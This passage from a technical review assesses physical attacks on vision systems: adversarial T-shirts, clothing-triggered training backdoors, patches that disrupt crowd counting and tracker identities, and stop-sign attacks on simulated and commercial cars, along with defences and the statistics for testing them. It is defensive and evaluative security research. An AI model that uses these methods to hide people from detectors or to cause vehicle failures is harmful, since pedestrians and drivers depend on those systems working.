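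In both studies, the errors came from objects that closely resembled the trigger, so a test of false activation should concentrate on such objects. If it uses only clothes that look nothing like the trigger, the false activation rate will probably be close to zero and not be very informative.

### Short clips, one wearer and older detectors

The longest clip lasts 22 seconds, which is enough time for someone to walk past a doorway but not to cross a station or wait on a platform. A longer recording would include more turns, changes in light and moments when other people block the shirt. The study's 16 main clips contain about 10,700 frames, but they provide far less independent evidence than 10,700 separate images would.

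The success rates come from clips in which only one person wears the trigger at a time. The researchers mention a group in matching uniforms as a possible target, which would be a dangerous scenario for self-driving cars, but they did not film one. The attack may well work on a group, since the detector makes a separate prediction for each person. But overlapping bodies could complicate the result, for example if one wearer covers another's bear.

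The four detectors date from 2015 to 2020. More recent designs include transformer-based detectors, which relate all parts of an image to one another and predict a set of boxes directly, without non-maximum suppression. *DETOUR* found that a backdoor in one such model could depend heavily on the trigger's position. When the researchers trained the model with small digital triggers in one corner of the image, the backdoor's average success rate across 144 image positions was only about 4%. A worn shirt appears in many positions in the training images, which probably reduces this problem, but tests on YOLOv3 cannot establish by how much.

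Some evidence suggests that video backdoors also work on newer models. In six *CIS-BA* videos, with distances of up to 17 metres, the umbrella backdoor hid people from YOLOv8, a 2023 model, in 98.8% of frames on average. The attacker changed only labels and had no control over training. Because the trigger is an arrangement of two objects, the result is stronger evidence for the general threat than for the T-shirt trigger.

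### What the study establishes

Ma and colleagues do not report results for a clean model on the clips, but their failed attack on Faster R-CNN can stand in for one. With poisoned data alone, that model detected the wearer in about 96% of frames in 14 of the 16 clips. A person in the blue shirt is therefore easy to detect in those scenes, so ordinary misses are very unlikely to explain why the other three detectors missed the wearer almost completely. The argument is weaker for the two car-park clips, where Faster R-CNN also missed the wearer most of the time.

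The study is good evidence that a cheap, ordinary garment can hide its wearer from a detector throughout short, continuous recordings, and that for some detectors the attacker only needs to supply training images. It also shows that a crowd does not protect a system by itself. In the court clips, the backdoor kept working with more than ten people in view, as long as the wearer faced the camera.

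The evidence that access to training matters is even stronger. Both backdoored versions of Faster R-CNN processed the same footage, so differences in light, distance or pose cannot explain why the success rate rose from 14% to 94%. It rose in all 16 clips. Controlling its own training would therefore protect a company that uses Faster R-CNN much more than one that uses YOLOv3, for which the poisoned images were enough for the attack to work.

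## What changes when several people are in view, or someone else wears the attack?

A claim that an attack "works in a crowd" can mean four different things, and a study may show one without testing the others.

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Does the wearer stay hidden when other people are in view? | How often the detector misses the wearer, with and without other people there |
| Does the detector still find the bystanders? | How often it misses them, with and without the attack in view |
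| Can several wearers hide at once? | The share of frames in which the detector misses all of them |
| Does the attack work for someone else? | A separate success rate for each wearer |

Most attackers would want the detector to keep finding the bystanders, because a screen showing a busy hall with no detection boxes would look like a fault. The best evidence on scenes with several people comes from work on an adversarial T-shirt and from the backdoor clips by Ma and colleagues, which had more than ten people in view. Neither group filmed several wearers at once.

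### How other people change the result

A passer-by who covers the pattern can make an attack fail. If the passer-by also covers most of the wearer, the detector may miss the wearer even without the pattern, so the attack seems to succeed. People also appear smaller when the camera takes in a crowd, which weakens the pattern but makes misses unrelated to the attack more common.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) can help the attacker. Suppose the wearer and a bystander each fill a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the bystander stands 30 pixels to the right. The two boxes have an IoU of 0.54. If NMS deletes boxes that overlap by more than 0.5, it keeps only the higher-scoring one. In ordinary clothes the wearer scores 0.9 and the bystander 0.8, so the detector reports the wearer. If a shirt lowers the wearer's score to 0.7, the detector reports the bystander instead, even though 0.7 would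 be a clear detection if the wearer stood alone. A weak attack may therefore be enough to hide the wearer in a dense crowd.

The same overlap can also make a successful attack look like a failure. The bystander's box has an IoU of 0.54 with the wearer's true box, so a test that accepts any box above 0.5 will record the wearer as detected. At the 0.1 threshold Zhou and colleagues used, this mistake can happen when the two people are up to 81 pixels apart. Testers can avoid this by labeling everyone in the frame and matching each box to at most one person, starting with the box-person pairs that overlap most.

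### The adversarial T-shirt with two or three people in view

Xu and colleagues count a frame as a success only if the detector misses the person in the adversarial T-shirt and also detects the bystander in ordinary clothes, so a pattern that made the detector miss everybody would score zero.

The researchers began with 40 short videos from an office, a lift, a corridor and two streets, 20 showing one person and 20 showing several. The shirt in these videos has a printed checkerboard, which let them measure how the cloth bends. They used 30 videos to optimise the pattern and the other 10 for a digital test, in which software placed the pattern on the shirt. The results do not separate the single-person videos from the others, so they cannot show whether having several people in view made a difference.

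For the physical test, the researchers printed the pattern and filmed 24 new videos with 928 frames in total. Each video shows two or three people walking side by side or at different distances from the camera, with one of them wearing the shirt.

| Test | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 74% | 61% |
| Physical, indoors | 64% | 50% |
| Physical, outdoors | 47% | 42% |
| Physical, new places and people | 59% | 48% |
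| All physical videos | 57% | 47% |

Each column shows results for a shirt optimised for that detector. In digital tests, a shirt made for one detector worked on the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. A pattern optimised against both reached 53% on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN.

A frame can fail because the detector found the wearer or because it missed the bystander. Missed bystanders are probably rare, since both detectors found more than 97% of people in ordinary clothes at the confidence threshold of 0.7. But that threshold is fairly high, which favours the attacker.

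The 59% rate for new places and people suggests that the shirt does not depend on the people it was optimised on. But this figure comes from only six videos with 236 frames. At an intracluster correlation of 0.5, those frames carry about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the true rate could be from about 30% to 80%. The place and the people also changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower outdoor rate to changing light, but the outdoor videos also seem to come from a new street, which may explain part of the difference.

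In a follow-up with five new people, the shirt succeeded in 73% of frames in an office where people moved around, 65% in a car park and 54% at a busy crossroads. Xu and colleagues conclude that clutter and crowds are probably the least of an attacker's concerns. Their results support only the weaker claim that a crowd does not stop the attack. The three places differ in more than the number of people, and the researchers did not film the crossroads when it was empty. A simpler shirt, optimised without simulated wrinkles, had a success rate of 37% in the main physical test but 51% to 69% here, so these recordings were probably easier for the attacker for reasons unrelated to the crowd.

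Covering the pattern had a clearer effect. With the camera one to two metres away, the attack succeeded in 63% of frames when the wearer ran on the spot, 53% when they crouched and 32% when they sat, which hides more of the shirt. A hand over the pattern could also make the attack fail. In a dense crowd, other people's bodies would cover the pattern too, so a good crowd test would record how much of the shirt is visible in each frame.

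### One patch to hide everyone

Some patches are designed to stop the detector from finding anything in the image. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) optimised a patch that does not have to touch the objects it hides. It hides them by attracting most of the detector's candidate boxes.

The patch filled about 4% to 8% of the image. On a standard set of photographs, it lowered YOLOv3's mean average precision, a measure of accuracy across all object categories, from 40.9 to 7.2 at a confidence threshold of 0.5. People had the highest score of any category with the patch present, at 23.1, so even on digital images the patch would not reliably hide everyone in a crowd.

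The physical test was a webcam demonstration using a patch on ordinary printer paper, with no reported success rate. The patch could suppress detections of moving objects as long as the patch itself stayed still. It had less effect on distant objects, and it had to be larger to hide objects when it was at the side of the picture. It could not suppress the most confident detections.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports a later attempt that failed. A drone filmed a Jeep with a four-foot-square patch on its roof. The researchers expected the patch to suppress detections of neighbouring objects but found no frame in which it worked as intended. Detecting vehicles from above is a different task from detecting people in a corridor, so this failure does not refute the webcam demonstration. But it does show that a strong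 digital result is poor evidence that image-wide suppression will work on camera.

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, instead put a see-through patch on the camera lens. The detector missed 42% of stop signs but still found nearly 80% of other objects. Such a patch can affect every object of one kind at once, but the attacker needs access to the camera.

### Several wearers at once

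Each person in a group needs their own worn pattern. If a shirt hides each wearer in 57% of frames and the results are independent, both people in a pair are hidden in 32% of frames, and all five people in a group of five are hidden in 6%. At 99% per wearer, the figure for five people would be 95%. Real results would not be independent, because the same light and distance affect the whole group, so all the wearers would tend to be hidden at once more often than under independence.

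Several patterns also make some defences less effective. *ObjectSeeker*, a defence by Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), divides the image along 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, one at a time. It runs the detector on each side of each line with the other side blanked out, which gives 120 partial images. If one of them excludes the whole patch but still shows enough of the person, the detector can find that person.

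Two patches can defeat this design. Suppose a person stands between two people of similar height in adversarial shirts. If a vertical line cuts off one shirt and keeps the person in view, the other shirt stays in view too. A horizontal line can cut off both shirts, but it leaves only the person's head or legs, which may not be enough for the detector. The defence can blank out two areas at once, but pairing the 120 masks gives about 7,000 combinations, some of them redundant. Blanking out two areas also leaves the detector less of the scene.

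Xiang and colleagues measured the effect with certified recall, the share of objects that the defended detector is proven to detect despite any patch of a given kind. Both columns use the same total patch area.

| Position of the patches | One patch, 1% of the image | Two patches, 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 51.7% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 24.6% |
| Over the object | 18.0% | 5.1% |

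The comparison is approximate because the two-patch test used 200 photographs and the other used about 5,000. A certified recall of 5.1% means that the proof does not cover the other 95% of objects, not that an attacker could hide them all. Even so, the drop is large for patches close to or over the object, the positions that matter most for people walking together in patterned clothes. An outfit that covers the whole body is even harder to defend against, since a mask that removes the pattern also removes most of the person.

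### Does it work for the next wearer?

The clearest evidence of differences between wearers comes from face recognition. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) photographed ten volunteers with seven accessories, including sunglasses and a fake beard. The poisoned images keep their correct labels and do not show the accessory. Instead, faint changes to their pixels teach the model to respond to it. The attack is meant to let one particular person pass as another. For example, an employee could put on sunglasses to get the chief executive's access rights.

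Five pairs of wearer and target, tested with the same sunglasses and the same limit on pixel changes, had average success rates of 98%, 51%, 49%, 22% and 0%. When the limit was doubled, all five pairs reached at least 97%. A weak attack can therefore work almost every time for one pair and never for another, and testing only a strong attack may hide that difference.

The targets also differed, which could explain part of that spread. In a separate comparison with a single target, the attack succeeded 99% of the time for one wearer and 87% for another. Dao and colleagues found that an ordinary model recognised the first wearer mainly by the area around the eyes, which the sunglasses cover, and the second mainly by the right cheek.

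A person detector does not have to tell people apart, so faces should matter much less. But height, build, long hair or a bag strap can change how much of a pattern the camera sees. Existing tests provide little evidence about these effects. Ma and colleagues showed their backdoor working on five students but gave no success rates, and Xu and colleagues reported only an average for their five new people. Measuring the variation would require each person to walk the same route several times in the same garment.

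### When a bystander sets off the backdoor

A backdoor that works for any wearer also works for strangers who happen to wear the trigger, such as other customers who bought the same T-shirt.

Dao and colleagues call accidental activation a key limitation of their attack. They took 8,104 additional photographs to measure two kinds of accidental activation, one where someone other than the intended person wears the real trigger and one where the intended person wears an object that resembles it.

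| Trigger | Someone else wears the trigger | Intended person wears a look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | 12.5% | 50.8% |
| Fake beard, corrected attack | 3.9% | 49.7% |
| Sunglasses | 13.9% | 0.7% |
| Sunglasses, corrected attack | 2.5% | 0.9% |

The corrected attack also optimises the poisoned images so that the model keeps recognising other people correctly when they wear the trigger. This removed most activations by the wrong person without lowering the attack's success rate, but it barely reduced activations by look-alikes. It also requires pictures of those other people wearing the trigger, which an attacker could not collect for every passer-by.

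These rates come from still photographs of faces. The researchers chose three look-alikes per trigger and call the choice entirely subjective, so the 50.8% and the 0.7% apply mostly to those objects. The T-shirt backdoor by Ma and colleagues showed a similar spread, with false activation rates from 0% to 14.5% for three other blue shirts.

Some apparent activations may not come from the backdoor. In one of Dao and colleagues' tests, a model trained without poisoned images mistook a volunteer in sunglasses for another person in 26% of photographs. The other person wore black glasses in most of the training images. Tests for false activations therefore need a clean model as a control, as do tests of the attack.

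*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026), the later version of the study, adds 90 public figures to the ten volunteers. Its success rate counts only photographs of the intended person with the trigger. With sunglasses as the trigger, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, but that figure would be the same if half the bystanders also set off the backdoor.

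Even a low false-activation rate adds up in a crowd. If each bystander independently has a 1% chance of setting off the backdoor while in view, the chance that at least one of 50 people does so is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all 50 people wear the same team shirt, they may all set off the backdoor or none of them may, and the chance of at least one false activation could be as low as 1%. Whatever the correlation between people, that chance can't exceed 50%, the sum of the individual chances. The average is half a false activation per crowd in every case, but 50 people vanishing together would be much more conspicuous than one.

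Studies should report the share of bystanders affected as well as the share of frames. A false activation rate of 1% of frames could mean that the model briefly misses every bystander or that it misses one in a hundred for the whole video.

### Attacks on the size of the crowd

Some systems estimate the size of a crowd without locating each person. A crowd-counting model turns a photograph into a density map, in which each head adds a small blob whose values sum to one, and then adds up the whole map to get the count. Hiding one person would lower the count by only one, so attackers try to shift the whole total. They could conceal dangerous crowding by lowering the count or cause a false alarm by raising it.

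Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting*, tested patches on five crowd-counting models, using photographs that show about 500 people on average. When they had full knowledge of one model, CSRNet, a patch covering 0.07% of the image raised its mean error from 68 people to 113, and a patch covering 5% raised it to 464. The attack was much weaker on the two models they had not used to make the patch, where even the largest patch raised the error only from 110 to 164 and from 101 to 170.

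The researchers also put a printed patch, meant to multiply the count by ten, in a shopping mall. Three models' counts rose by 252%, 526% and 983%, but the other two fell by 77% and 100%. The researchers treat any large error as a success, though an attacker who wanted a false alarm would have failed on two of the five models. They call their physical evaluation "somewhat weak". The test covered only one location, so it shows that a printed patch can disrupt a count, but not how often or in which direction.

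Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) ran a broader physical test in *Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting*. They took 110 photographs of printed patches in schools, cafes, underground stations and other places, with between no people and dense crowds in view. The patches were 5 to 40 centimetres across, and the camera was 1 to 5 metres away. DM-Count, a model they had not used to make the patch, had a mean error of 135 people.

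That figure is hard to interpret without the model's ordinary error on the same scenes. Without a patch, DM-Count was wrong by an average of 58 people in dense crowds and 7 in street scenes on two standard sets of photographs, so the patch probably caused much of the error. In digital tests, however, patches made for other models barely affected SASNet, a recent design whose error in dense crowds rose from 53 people to at most 57.

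Backdoors can also change a model's count of the people in a crowd. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting*, used a pattern of rain, snow or light across the whole image as the trigger and altered the head counts given for the poisoned training images. In one test on street scenes, they tried to make five models output 20% of the true count whenever rain appeared. With 10% to 20% of the training images poisoned, the models output between 14% and 59% of the true count. When the target was three times the true count, they output about 2.5 to 3 times the true count.

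As a control, the study tested clean models on the same rain pattern. Their counts were between 78% and 125% of the true count, so the rain itself explains only a small part of the effect. On ordinary images, the models with the 20% target stayed within about 8% of the true count on average. With the threefold target, four of the five stayed within about 5%, but the fifth overcounted by 23%.

All of these backdoor tests were digital. Small square triggers hardly changed the count, which suggests that a single T-shirt would make a poor trigger for this kind of model. Rain would be a strange trigger in practice, because if real rain activated the backdoor, the attacker could not control when the count went wrong.

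### How many people did the studies test?

The table lists the people in the main tests of worn or carried attacks. A dash means the study did not test a crowd.

| Study | People in view | Different wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, main physical test | 2–3 | One per video, total unclear |
| Xu and colleagues, follow-up | Up to a crowd at a crossroads | Up to 5 |
| Ma and colleagues, videos | 2 to more than 10 | One per clip, total unclear |
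| Ma and colleagues, pictures of students | 5 | 5 |
| Hu and colleagues | – | 3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | – | 3 |
| Cao and colleagues | – | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | – | 5 |
| Wenger and colleagues | – | 10 |
| Dao and colleagues | – | 10 |

Such small groups can show that an attack is not tied to one person, but not that it works for nearly everyone. If an attack succeeds for all three people who try it, it could still fail for up to 63% of the population at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 45% with five successful wearers and 26% with ten. These figures assume the wearers are a random sample, which volunteers from one laboratory are not. Dao and colleagues' ten volunteers, for example, were nine men and one woman, all Asian.

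Showing that false activations are rare takes even more people. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of bystanders set off a backdoor, a tester would need to test 299 independent bystanders and see no false activations. Six recordings of different crowds, each with 50 people in view, would provide enough bystanders.

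## Does hiding a person from a detector also defeat tracking over time?

Hiding a person from a detector usually doesn't defeat tracking, as long as the detector still finds the person every second or so. A tracker links detections across frames and gives each person a lasting identity, which it keeps through short gaps. To end a track, a hiding attack has to succeed in many consecutive frames. Hiding someone from the moment they enter the view is easier, because the tracker then never starts a track for them. Other attacks leave the person visible but make the tracker confuse them with someone else.

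### How a tracker follows a person

Most trackers repeat four steps for every frame, as Jia, Lu and colleagues describe in *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (2020).

1. Predict. The tracker stores a position, size and speed for each person it follows. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, uses them to predict where the person's box will be in the next frame. It usually assumes movement in a straight line at constant speed.
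2. Match. The detector draws its boxes on the new frame. The tracker compares them with the predicted boxes, usually by IoU, and chooses the pairs that fit best overall. Some trackers also compare people's appearance, a technique known as re-identification.
3. Update. Each matched detection corrects the stored position and speed of its track.
4. Keep or delete. A track without a match stays alive and continues along its predicted path. After a set number of missed frames, the tracker deletes it. A new track starts only after several consecutive detections, which filters out brief false ones.

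Suppose a woman's box is 100 pixels wide and moves 4 pixels to the right per frame. If the detector misses her for 20 frames while she keeps walking at the same speed, she and the predicted box both move 80 pixels, so the boxes still match when the detector finds her again and she keeps her identity. If she instead stops as soon as the detector loses her, the predicted box ends up 80 pixels away from her and the IoU is only 0.11. A tracker that requires an IoU of at least 0.3 would reject the match and later give her a new identity, even though it has not yet deleted the old track.

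In an identity switch, a person's identity number changes to a new one or to someone else's. An operator can still see a box on the person, but the system has lost the link to where that person was before. Track loss means the tracker has no active track for a person who is still in view.

### How many misses in a row end a track

Suppose a tracker deletes a track after 30 missed frames in a row, or one second at 30 frames per second. If an attack hides a person in 90% of frames, and frames are independent, the chance that it hides them throughout a given 30-frame run is 0.9^30, or about 4%. At 98% per frame, the chance is about 55%. The table shows how the deletion limit affects this chance.

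| Frames in which the attack succeeds | 5 misses in a row | 30 misses in a row | 60 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 90% | 55% | 30% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 55% |

These figures apply to one particular stretch of video, and a long run of misses is more likely in a longer recording. Over 180 frames, the 90% attack has about a 54% chance of producing at least one run of 30 misses.

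In practice, missed detections cluster, so even that figure can be too low. If an attack works in every frame while the wearer faces the camera and in 80% of frames while they stand side-on, it may average 90% and still end the track every time. The adversarial outfit by Zhou and colleagues succeeded in 86% of frames. If frames were independent, it would have about a 1% chance of hiding its wearer for 30 given frames, but in 40% of clips it hid the wearer for about 180. Evenly spaced detections have the opposite effect, since an attack that fails in every tenth frame also averages 90% but never ends the track.

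Preventing a track from starting can be much easier than ending one. If a tracker needs six detections in a row to start a track, and the detector finds the wearer in 10% of frames independently, the chance that it finds them in six given consecutive frames is one in a million. But detections cluster, and walking side-on to the camera for a fifth of a second may be enough to start a track.

A per-frame score can also overstate an attack's effect on a tracker. Under the 0.5 IoU rule, an attack can count as successful even if the detector still draws a box around the person's head and shoulders, and the tracker may use that box to continue the track.

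### The 98% requirement and attacks on the tracker

Jia and colleagues found that an attack on the detector alone needs a success rate above 98% to affect tracking reliably. Their tracker for 30-frame-per-second driving video started a track after six detections and deleted it after 60 missed frames. An attack that succeeds in 59 of 60 frames, a 98.3% success rate, therefore fails to delete the track.

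That percentage applies to a single two-second stretch, so it is not a minimum for a whole recording. An attack that succeeds in 50% of a recording's frames could delete the track if those successes formed one long gap in detection. If an attack succeeds in 98.3% of frames and each frame is independent, it would hide the person in all 60 frames of a given stretch only about 36% of the time.

In 2020, Jia and colleagues knew of no attack that came close to the required rate. Wang, Man and colleagues still wrote in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) that none had reached it. The T-shirt backdoor by Ma and colleagues is probably a counterexample, because the final YOLOv3 model missed the wearer in every frame of 11 clips, each at least six seconds long. The 69-frame gap in the driving test by Cao and colleagues would also exceed the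 60-frame limit, but the tracker would delete the pedestrian's track only about 0.3 seconds before the gap ended.

Jia and colleagues also designed an attack on the tracker itself, called tracker hijacking. It erases an object's box and creates a false one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and calculates the wrong speed. By the time the detector works normally again, the track has moved away and no longer matches the real object.

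When the attack fooled the detector for three frames in a row, hijacking succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while hiding the object succeeded at most about 25% of the time. One frame was enough for hijacking in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how strongly the tracker weighted new detections. The false track could last for two seconds, while the real object had no track for a fifth of a second.

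This is good evidence that a tracker can prolong a very short error, but weak evidence of a physical threat. The researchers edited video files, using 20 vehicle clips hand-picked from 100. A printed patch would have to erase one box and place another precisely, and Wang, Man and colleagues report that later work questioned whether this is practical.

### PapMOT: a printed patch that disrupts identities

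*PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) combined a similar idea with a printable patch. The patch lowers the detector's confidence in the real person and creates a false box that overlaps the real box. The tracker may then assign the person's identity to the false box.

The researchers first pasted the patch into public tracking videos. They measured an identity obfuscation rate, the number of identity switches divided by the maximum they considered possible. The table shows this rate for ByteTrack, a widely used tracker. The first three datasets contain pedestrians, and BDD100K contains driving scenes.

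| Attack | Target | MOT15 | MOT17 | MOT20 | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | Detector | 5.8% | 6.0% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Cardboard pattern by Thys and colleagues | Detector | 8.2% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Tracker hijacking | Both | 29.0% | 25.4% | 27.0% | 13.5% |
| Tracklet-Switch | Both | 55.4% | 42.3% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| PapMOT | Both | 65.9% | 79.5% | 53.9% | 38.8% |

The two patterns made only for detectors rarely changed the identity the tracker assigned to a person, though they lowered its overall accuracy. When Long and colleagues left out the part of the optimisation that makes the false box resemble the person's, PapMOT's rate on MOT17 fell from 79.5% to 7.2%. The false box therefore causes most of the identity switches.

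PapMOT's best result overstates how well the attack works, because the researchers optimised the patch partly on MOT17. They also applied the patch to half of all the boxes in the videos, which would correspond to every second person in a crowd carrying one. Tracklet-Switch and tracker hijacking edit pixels directly, so neither can be carried out in front of a camera in the form tested.

For the physical tests, Long and colleagues printed patches on 50-centimetre foam boards and filmed three kinds of scene.

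- One pedestrian carried a patch. The detector drew an extra box, and the pedestrian's identity switched within 30 frames.
- Two pedestrians crossed paths, one of them with a patch. The tracker gave the carrier two identities, and an identity switch occurred as they passed. Without the patch, both kept their identities.
- A pedestrian walked behind a stationary patch that the tracker had mistaken for a person. The pedestrian's identity changed immediately.

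Plain white boards, plain black boards and an ordinary picture of the same size did not change the carrier's identity, so covering part of the body probably does not explain the effect.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that their physical evaluation is mainly qualitative. It shows that such a switch can happen but gives no success rate over repeated walks. The three patches worked only at distances between 0.8 and 4.1 metres, and generally within 15 degrees of facing the camera. The patch with the longest range worked over a stretch of 2.9 metres, which a person walking towards the camera crosses in about two seconds. That is enough time for a switch within 30 frames, but a camera high on a wall would usually be too far away or at too steep an angle for the patch to work.

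### Swapping identities without a patch

A person can also disrupt a tracker just by how they walk. Wang, Man and colleagues studied walkers who abruptly changed pace near another person, so that the tracker's constant-speed prediction was wrong. The detector received unaltered images of both people, so a per-frame test for hiding would not detect the attack.

In rooftop recordings with similarly dressed walkers, the attack transferred an identity from one person to the other in 30% of attempts on SORT, a simple tracker, and in 45% on Deep OC-SORT, which also compares appearance. Ordinary walks with crossing paths caused the same error in 8% and 14% of cases, so the attack had a real effect, though most attempts failed.

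The attack never worked on StrongSORT in these rooftop recordings. The researchers suggest that this tracker's more flexible motion model may explain its resistance. Different clothes helped some of the trackers that compare appearance, and lowered the attack's success rate on Deep OC-SORT from 45% to 23%. A result for one tracker is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both receive the same detection boxes.

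### Stop signs and pedestrians in simulated driving

Research on driving also tests whether the car behaves differently. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed printed adversarial stop signs from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often four detectors found the signs at each distance, then used those rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, route planning and brakes.

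None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although one had a per-frame success rate of 71%. The attacks worked mainly at long range. By the time the car had to brake, the detector had found the sign often enough for the tracker to follow it. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 mph, and the detector found the adversarial sign in 90% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from the sign.

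The 71% miss rate was also largely due to distance. YOLOv2 detected no ordinary stop signs beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same distances as the attack, it missed 66% of ordinary signs, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

The researchers then optimised patches for the distances at which a car can still brake. In cases where the car always stopped for an ordinary sign, the redesigned patches caused violations in about 70% of runs on average. The earlier patches therefore posed a low risk partly because of their design, and the tracker offered limited protection against an attack designed for the whole system.

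The results also depended on the system's settings. One of the older attacks caused violations in half of the runs at 35 mph when braking was gentle and tracks expired after five missed frames, but it caused none with maximum braking.

Hiding a pedestrian was easier. The adversarial T-shirt by Xu and colleagues led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned version in 82%. The original shirt's rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector and speed. The researchers pasted the pattern onto filmed footage, so a real shirt may cause fewer collisions. Their table of collision rates also has no column for an ordinary shirt for comparison.

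The simulator may underestimate attacks in one respect. It removed detections at random, at the rate measured for each distance, but real misses cluster and can produce longer gaps.

### Commercial cars that store earlier detections

Tests on real cars produced even fewer successes. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published hiding attacks on four commercial cars. They used two versions of each attack, optimised against different detectors, on five combinations of car and sign type, for a total of 30 tests. They repeated each test three times. The attack never worked in 28 of the tests and worked every time in the other two, both on the same car's stop-sign recognition.

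The researchers then showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object less than three seconds after losing sight of it, but these three cars stored the sign's location until they had passed it.

With such a memory, one brief detection can defeat a hiding attack. Suppose the approach consists of *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack succeeds in them with independent probabilities *f*₁ to *f*ₘ. The researchers estimate the chance of success for the whole approach as follows:

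hiding a real sign = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ)

If each attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in each of five stretches, a hiding attack works 3% of the time and a false sign works 97% of the time. Memory therefore protects against missed signs but makes false ones more dangerous.

In outdoor tests of printed signs on the detectors they were designed for, the three hiding attacks had average per-frame success rates of 57%, 87% and 48%. For hiding a sign during the whole approach, the formula gives chances of only 7%, 45% and 5%. The real chances could be higher if successes cluster, so that one successful stretch is usually followed by another.

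Memory is probably not the main reason the attacks failed on the commercial cars. Both successful attacks were on a car that stored stop signs for at least a minute. The one car that did not store them resisted all six attacks. A simpler explanation is that patterns optimised against public detectors often do not work on a manufacturer's own model.

The result also applies only partly to surveillance. A car can store a sign's location for as long as necessary because the sign stays in one place, but a person's stored position quickly becomes useless as they move.

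### Per-frame tests can mislead in both directions

Dela Cruz and colleagues argue in their surveillance survey that an attack with impressive results on single images may be weak against a system that tracks people, while an attack that looks modest may be more serious if it corrupts someone's tracked identity for a long time. The survey supports this with other groups' research and reports no new experiments.

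The first half of the argument has strong support. The older stop-sign attacks had per-frame success rates of up to 71% but caused no violations in the main simulations, and the detector patches in the *PapMOT* comparison rarely changed the identities of tracked people.

An attack can plausibly defeat tracking without hiding anyone from the detector, but evidence from real recordings is limited. The walking attack scores zero on any test for hiding, yet it transferred identities in up to 45% of rooftop attempts, though it never worked on StrongSORT in that setting. PapMOT's physical tests show an identity switch but do not establish how often switches occur or how long the system takes to correct them.

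A useful test would therefore run several trackers on the same footage, with and without the attack. It would report track losses, identity switches and how long each error lasted, as well as how many missed frames it takes for each tracker to delete a track.

### Defences that use consistency over time

The simplest defence is to keep lost tracks for longer before deleting them. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of succeeding in each frame, raising the limit from 30 to 60 consecutive missed frames lowers the chance that it succeeds throughout a given stretch of that length, and so deletes the track, from 4% to 0.2%. But false and hijacked tracks also last longer, and in a crowd the tracker has more time to attach an old identity to the wrong person.

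Another option is to look for implausible changes, such as boxes that jump, split or vanish in the middle of a room. *F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) confuses trackers by erasing real detections and adding false ones. Wang, Man and colleagues expect that consistency checks could detect such false boxes because the boxes move erratically. The same checks would be less effective against PapMOT, whose false box stays close to a real person, and against the walking attack, in which every box is correct.

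*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) presents Themis, a defence that searches selected key frames for a small region with an unusually strong influence on the detector, then covers it. For the frames in between, Themis saves time by estimating the region's movement from the motion of the pixels instead of searching again. In the paper's tests, Themis raised the detector's mean average precision from 0.03 to 0.66, where 1 is a perfect score.

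Covering the suspicious regions raised the detection rate for objects with a patch from 18% to 73%. That may be enough for a tracker to follow a person if the remaining misses are independent from frame to frame, since the chance of missing someone in five given frames in a row would then be about 0.1%. But if the detector misses the same few people in every frame, those people stay hidden and the tracker does not help.

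If Themis misses the patch in a key frame, it also leaves the patch uncovered in the frames that follow. Because it searches for a small, concentrated region, a pattern spread over a whole outfit may be harder for it to find.

All of these defences have trouble when the detector makes the same error in every frame. If a garment hides its wearer from the first frame to the last, no track breaks and no box jumps, and the output looks the same as for an empty corridor. Comparing frames from one camera's detector cannot reveal the hidden person, so the system needs a second source of information. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest looking for disagreements between visible-light and thermal cameras, though some newer attacks are designed to fool both.

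### Models that take video as input

Some newer models process a series of frames together, so an error in a few of them might not affect their output, but a printed pattern is in view for much longer. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, attached printed textures to real objects and filmed people handling them. Their main target was V-JEPA 2, a video model that can recognise actions and predict the next one.

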